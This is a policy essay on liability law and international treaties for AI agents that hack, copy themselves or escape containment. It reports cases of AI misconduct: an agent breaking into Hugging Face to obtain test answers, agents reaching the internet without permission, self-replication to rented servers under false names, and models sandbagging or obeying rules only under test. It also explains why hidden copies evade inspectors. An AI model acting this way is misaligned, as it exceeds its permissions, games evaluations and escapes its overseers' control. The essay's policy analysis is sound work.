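Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. That phrase describes the agent's state of mind, which is hard to make sense of when the agent is software. The bill would be clearer if it required the operator to be reckless.

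The bill goes further for developers, who would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Any company that tests its models' hacking skills would meet the knowledge condition, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Reasonableness is a familiar test for awarding compensation but a low standard for imprisoning someone, and Murphy says executives could go to prison.

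Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing such offences. This could be the bill's most useful power, because a judge could halt a badly contained test before it hurt anyone outside the company.

Britain has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before such agents existed, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

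### What a victim would have to prove

A victim who wants compensation has several possible claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty when a model acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care and broke it, which caused a loss the law compensates | Showing that a careful developer would have foreseen the danger |
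| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Persuading a court that AI development belongs in this category |
| American product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Showing that the model is a product and that its design or warnings were defective |
| EU product liability, new rules | A defect caused death, injury or damage to private property or data | The rules exclude companies' losses and products never put on the market or into service |

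*Negligence.* American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $200,000 and would remove a 5% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so a careful company would pay for the isolation.

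P, the probability of harm, is hard to estimate for behaviour that nobody has seen before. Each incident makes it easier, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that more frequent breaches would make the next one more foreseeable. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

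Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved the test. Such records could protect a company that weighed the risks properly, but they could also be a claimant's best evidence if staff noticed a danger and went ahead anyway.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI acted autonomously, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue* (2026). The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. California courts also generally refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. A company that spends millions investigating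 an AI intrusion could face the same objection.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as such an activity. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use as a defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

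The bill suits self-replication better than California's definition of catastrophic risk does. It adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so nobody would have to decide whether damage done by many copies was a single incident. The bill requires the developer, rather than the particular model, to have exceeded 10^26 operations in a training run, so the company's smaller models would also count if they were capable of causing a catastrophe. The institute's own summary applies the threshold to the models instead.

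All frontier developers who contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. The developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Someone who released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Companies that only rent out servers would be exempt from liability under the bill, but not under other laws.

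*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is locked inside an AI laboratory. This is somewhat overstated, since American courts can order a company to hand over documents. But the documents may not explain why a model acted as it did, because the developer may not know either. Strict liability would not require that explanation.

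The usual objection to strict liability is that it punishes careful developers along with careless ones and may discourage useful work. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything it will do. But a careful developer should cause fewer catastrophes and so pay less on average. The bill's high threshold limits the burden on developers but would leave victims of smaller incidents with the ordinary rules, and Hugging Face would probably get nothing under the bill.

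The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues in Transformer. This rule fits the Hugging Face breach much better, because the victim had no part in the test. It would also stop a developer from escaping liability by saying it never intended the model's actions.

The final text would have to specify whose intentions count. If an agent copied itself to obey an operator's order to stay available, as in the Shanghai experiment, the developer might not have intended the copying, but the operator might have accepted it. The sponsors can still settle this. Rep. Sara Jacobs's co-sponsor, Don Beyer, said in a November statement from her office that they were seeking advice on the text.

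Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill is meant to clarify who is liable when a developer's agents cause harm.

### Product liability in the United States

Manufacturers are often liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. Whether an autonomous agent counts as a defective product is still unsettled, according to The Next Web.

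The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle part of the liability question by treating AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that people could sue a developer for a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express promise about the product, or under strict liability. For a design claim, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. They could rely on circumstantial evidence if the harm is of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes.

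The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer as someone who makes a product for their own use or for use by others, so the bill might cover a company whose internal model escaped.

A feasible alternative design could be hard to find if the defect is a model's tendency to deceive, because nobody can yet train a highly capable model that reliably never does so. The claimant might do better to argue that the containment was defective, since a more secure sandbox is easier to design than a perfectly honest model. Under Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, claimants wouldn't need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

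A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective, including the quality of its control mechanisms, its security and its testing before deployment. These factors address loss of control more directly than the traditional test of whether a product works as consumers expect, because a model that nobody can stop could be defective even if it performs every task perfectly.

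### The new European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, so a victim can claim for harm from a defective AI system without proving carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

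These presumptions could help victims of a model whose behaviour nobody can explain. But only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury or for damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover its costs. A developer also isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, a defence that would probably cover most models that escape during a test.

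Under another defence, a manufacturer is normally not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some cases. A developer could argue that its model hid a dangerous tendency from the best tests then available. The defence could therefore reward successful deception, because this argument would be more convincing the better the model was at hiding the tendency.

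The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims outside the directive therefore depend mainly on each member state's ordinary law.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Compensation comes after the harm, which may be too late with superintelligence. On 12 November 2026, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

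California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A judge can order a company to stop such a practice, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm. This avoids the problem of intent that makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) so hard to apply.

But private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a future threat to humanity isn't such a loss. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff and money to counter a practice, as long as it didn't do so only for the lawsuit. Public Citizen and the other groups may be able to rely on that ruling. The state's attorney general can sue under the same law without having lost anything.

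The groups would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is unfair. Courts often decide this by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness, which here would mean weighing the possible end of humanity against medical discoveries. California judges sometimes decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, so a complete halt seems unlikely. A narrower order is easier to imagine, such as one forbidding a company to test hacking agents without safeguards until it has a secure sandbox.

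### AI designed to obey the law

All these rules put pressure on people to build safer systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses another approach, "legal alignment", which means designing AI itself to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Its example is a start-up whose agents research the market and build a prototype with no human oversight. Whatever their legal status, the agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, for instance by respecting or ignoring a website's terms of use.

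A developer could train a model to refuse illegal acts even when they would help it finish a task, and lawmakers could require evidence that the training worked before the model is released. An agent that reliably followed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would not have broken into Hugging Face to get test answers. Unlike a damages claim, this safeguard works before anyone suffers a loss.

Much of the law applies only to people, and no statute plainly tells a model not to copy itself. Designers could address this gap by having the model avoid anything that would be illegal if a human did it. Kolt notes that California and New York already take this approach when they define catastrophic risk. An employee who secretly sent a company's confidential model to an outside server could be stealing a trade secret, so a model following this rule shouldn't send itself there either.

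It would be hard to check whether such training had worked. A model that recognises tests might obey the law only during them. Legal rules also often depend on judgement, and a model skilled at legal argument could find a reading that permits its planned action.

Kolt expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as follow it, and so to influence the rules that govern them. Requiring a superintelligent system to obey the law would give people little protection if the system could also persuade them to change it.

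### Legal personhood and companies run by AI

Lawmakers could also make an AI system a legal person, able to own property and be sued. The law already treats companies this way, and some places have given temples and a river the same status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so for now. A company's decisions trace back to people, while even the developer of an AI system may not be able to explain its decisions. If the system were liable, the people who profit from it could use it to avoid liability themselves. A victim might win in court but collect nothing because the system had no money. The Future of Life Institute's model bill states that an AI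 model is not a legal person and can't be a party to a lawsuit.

Punishing an AI system would also be difficult. Chesterman cites writers who have suggested reprogramming robot criminals or, in extreme cases, destroying them. A self-replicating model could have hundreds of identical copies, and a court order to destroy one would leave the others running.

He is more open to creating corporate structures for AI systems. People would own a company run by an AI agent, and the company could hold a bank account, sign contracts and pay damages. Victims would then know whom to sue. The owners would have a reason to watch the agent, because its mistakes would cost them money.

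The main objection is limited liability, which normally means that owners lose only what they invested. Someone could put $10,000 into such a company and let its agent take risks that might cost others $10 million. Courts can make owners pay in cases of fraud or injustice, but a claimant can't count on it. Lawmakers could instead require each company to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm its agent might plausibly do. But a model that escaped in secret would have little reason to register a company.

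### Where damages stop working

Liability discourages risky behaviour only up to what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A company that cared only about money would not pay $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though this would prevent 20 times as much expected harm. If a superintelligence took control from people, there might be no court left to award damages.

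Hidden copies of an AI make a case harder to prove. A victim may see only an intrusion from a rented server, paid for with a stolen card, and not know that AI was involved. If the copies had spread abroad, each could lead investigators to another server company that keeps different records and is subject to different privacy laws.

Under strict liability, the victim would need to identify the model but not the particular copy, because the developer would be liable for every copy. Leading developers could make identification easier by keeping test results that help investigators recognise a model from its behaviour. It would be harder to identify a freely available model that many people had modified. The Future of Life Institute's bill at least gives victims six years to sue from the time they discovered the injury, or reasonably should have.

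### What insurance could add

Compulsory insurance would secure some of the money for compensation before an accident. Chesterman recommends that developers provide financial security for potential harm, and insurance is the most obvious form. An insurer has reasons to inspect a developer's sandbox, ask about past incidents and charge more for risky tests. A company might then improve its monitoring to lower its premium, before any court ruled against it.

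Insurers would find it difficult to set the right premium, because they work from past losses and have almost no record of models escaping. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time. If thousands of businesses used the same model and it misbehaved everywhere at once, they could all claim together.

The nuclear industry offers a guide to how much insurance might cover. American law requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million in insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. A similar scheme could pay for many serious AI incidents, but it would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would also do nothing about a risk that neither the developer nor the insurer had noticed.

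### No victim, no claim

If a model quietly copies itself to a rented server and causes no harm, nobody has a good claim for damages. The company renting out the server has been paid and has lost nothing. It might show that the model broke its terms of use by giving a false name, but a court would have little to award. Strict liability and product liability rules don't apply without harm, and an insurer would have no claim to pay.

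A criminal case would be almost as difficult. The model rented the server, so it didn't hack any outside computer, and the only machines it may have used without permission belonged to its own developer. Under the proposed changes to the CFAA, the developer would be both the victim and the suspect. If the copy later caused a catastrophe, the Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer above the bill's compute threshold pay, but only if investigators could connect the copy to that developer.

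## Agreements between countries

Investigators who trace an escaped copy to its developer may still be unable to stop it, because it is running in a country whose laws don't cover it. They would have to ask that country's police for help, which often takes months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with some 80 members, speeds up the first step by requiring each member to keep a contact point open 24 hours a day and to be able to make companies preserve a server's data quickly. But these powers serve criminal investigations, and a copy that harms nobody may involve no crime. In Palisade's demonstration, the copies passed through three member countries and then reached India, which has long declined to join.

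A national ban on superintelligence would not stop developers in other countries, so the American and British ban bills would require their governments to seek an international agreement. Neither duty would bind any other country, and a government could fulfil it by negotiating, even if the talks failed.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

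### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The United States and China would run MIRI's proposed treaty together as the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that would handle the daily work.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which resembles one of the tests in Sanders and Casar's bill. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft relies on limits on computing power. It treats anyone who trains a model beyond those limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended.

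| Training operations | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

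The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading ones in August 2025, to allow for improvements in algorithms. That allowance may already be used up. If efficiency has improved sixfold in the past year, 10^24 operations now achieve what took 6 × 10^24 a year ago, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 needed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

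The treaty would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into data centres that it had declared to the technical body. Each country would also have to update its list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the limits on a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would be slow.

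Better algorithms would weaken this protection too. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to about two within two years to remain as safe. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall to less than half a chip over the same period. The draft therefore also bans research into more capable general-purpose AI. The researchers concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

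Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of chips. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means, which could include sabotage or an attack on a data centre. They would try to settle the dispute before taking this final step, which could start a war if the violator had nuclear weapons. But without it, a determined government could accept the sanctions and continue the project.

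### What inspectors could check

Earlier drafts also relied on limiting computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison works best for large data centres. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company.

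| What a treaty might limit | How inspectors could check it | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, site visits | High |
| Production and sale of AI chips | Factory records, serial numbers | High if the chipmaking countries take part |
| Training in declared data centres | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant features in the chips | Fairly high |
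| Small or scattered training runs | Sales records, tip-offs | Low |
| Research on algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Low |
| Hidden copies of a model | Odd behaviour by a customer or a server | Very low |

Chip sales are traceable because so few companies can make the best chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to it, but follows its principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement.

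Research is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. That argument is reasonable for human researchers, but it gets weaker as AI agents take over more of the work, because a small team could then do in private what once took a large laboratory.

MIRI's treaty would do least about self-replication. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments would fit in the memory of two H100s, far below the treaty's limit of 16. Training the smaller Qwen model that copied itself took about 6 × 10^24 operations, according to the earlier rough estimate. The treaty would stop anyone from training another like it, but people could keep running the existing one because, as Scher and colleagues accept, nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

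A covert copy of an AI system could run on a small server that inspectors never visit. Even in a declared data centre, inspectors would mainly be looking for forbidden training.

Scher and colleagues chose to control training because controls on running models would be more intrusive. They warn that this works only if governments act before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Given METR's findings about the pace of research at Anthropic, it is less certain than it was in 2025 that governments still have time to act.

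### International red lines

A simpler approach is to agree on a few things that no AI system may do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Two of its five red lines cover self-replication and covert operation. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

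The line on copying concerns what a model is able to do, so some existing models may already have crossed it. Palisade's researchers approved of their agents' copying, but the agents needed little or no help. The line on deception is narrower, covering a model that fakes poor results on a test of its hacking skills but not one that deletes an embarrassing entry from a log.

A larger campaign followed in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines. The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN* describes these as internationally agreed bans on uses too risky to allow under any circumstances. The campaign's examples include AI that can replicate itself without human authorisation. More than 60 organisations, including the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, backed the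 appeal, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that some senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not.

Neither document has legal force. The 2025 signatories wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, no treaty contained a red line on self-replication or on deceiving overseers.

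### The appeal to the Security Council

A year after that campaign began, two of the chief executives who hadn't signed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also spoke. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

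Amodei made the most specific requests: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Common tests would help detect covert operation, because satellites can't show whether a model deceives its developer. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. Delangue also asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he warned against "fear-based narratives" and called the unequal distribution of powerful AI the biggest risk (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)).

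Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. The race "is not a law of nature", he said, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He has a point, because a company that asks governments to restrain everyone can still choose to slow down first.

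The Council could adopt a resolution requiring every country to make developers report escaped models. In 2004 it adopted a similar one, Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. But the September meeting was only a briefing, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

### What governments have agreed since

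The two countries did make a small agreement of their own later that week, when President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention the channel in one sentence and don't define "incident". By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

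Experts disagree about what the channel will cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The quiet copy would probably fit neither description, even on a Chinese server, because it rents its machine and hurts nobody.

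Triolo also notes that each government would first need a domestic law requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so officials in Washington might learn from the news that an AI had escaped and have no further information to share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Even a written version would cover only military decisions, not a model that escaped from a company.

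Other countries have gone further in written statements. Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as just a call to action. In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. These promises directly address loss of control, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that nobody has explained how to enforce them. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

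Britain did not join the joint statement but has promised to seek global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, but a country must also ratify the treaty to be bound by its duties.

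The convention requires its parties to identify and reduce risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't mention self-replication or superintelligence. Parties must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, and a government worried about superintelligence could cite this duty. But the government would be free to decide that no ban was necessary.

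The convention has gaps similar to those in domestic law. It exempts national defence and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might meet that condition if it exposed personal data, but a harmless escape probably would not. The convention also has no inspectors or fines.

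### Could a treaty against superintelligence work?

Rivals have accepted intrusive limits before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan and other naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow each gave up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and admitted the other side's inspectors hundreds of times. The treaty worked despite their distrust, partly because it didn't depend on trust. AI chips are expensive, come from few factories and need conspicuous buildings, which makes them easier to track than many weapons. A government also gains nothing if a superintelligence that nobody controls appears first in its own country.

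A treaty could also start small. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building, much as arms control did, and the new incident channel could be one such stage. Chips offer some leverage over countries that refuse to join. On 15 November ten countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration places no limits on AI, but a treaty that tracked chips would need many of the same governments to take part.

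The technical case against a treaty is that it would have to work almost perfectly. Nuclear arms control can survive some cheating, because a few hidden warheads hardly change the balance between large arsenals. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people still generally regard as a success. But one hidden superintelligence could make MIRI's treaty fail. The controls also depend on AI continuing to need thousands of chips, and a single discovery could change that. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

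The political objections are more immediate. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that fears about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global body (Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump puts the American lead over China at a year or more and says he won't slow development. From that position, a freeze seems to benefit China, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty.

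China's government sounds more willing. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. But he also urged countries to promote open-source models and attacked major powers that seek "digital hegemony". MIRI's treaty would conflict with both positions, since it would ban new open models above its threshold and give two governments a veto over everyone else's AI. China would also have to let American inspectors into its data centres while the US restricts China's access to chips. The US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit.

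The objections are currently stronger, mainly because the American government rejects the aim of a treaty as well as its terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An accident could change this, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did for nuclear weapons. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

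PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join the EU in admitting AI models to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits, and hope to have a common plan ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. This could work without a treaty or American consent, because developers would lose a lot of revenue if they were shut out of so many markets. Like the EU's rules, it would do little to constrain a laboratory that used its best model only internally.
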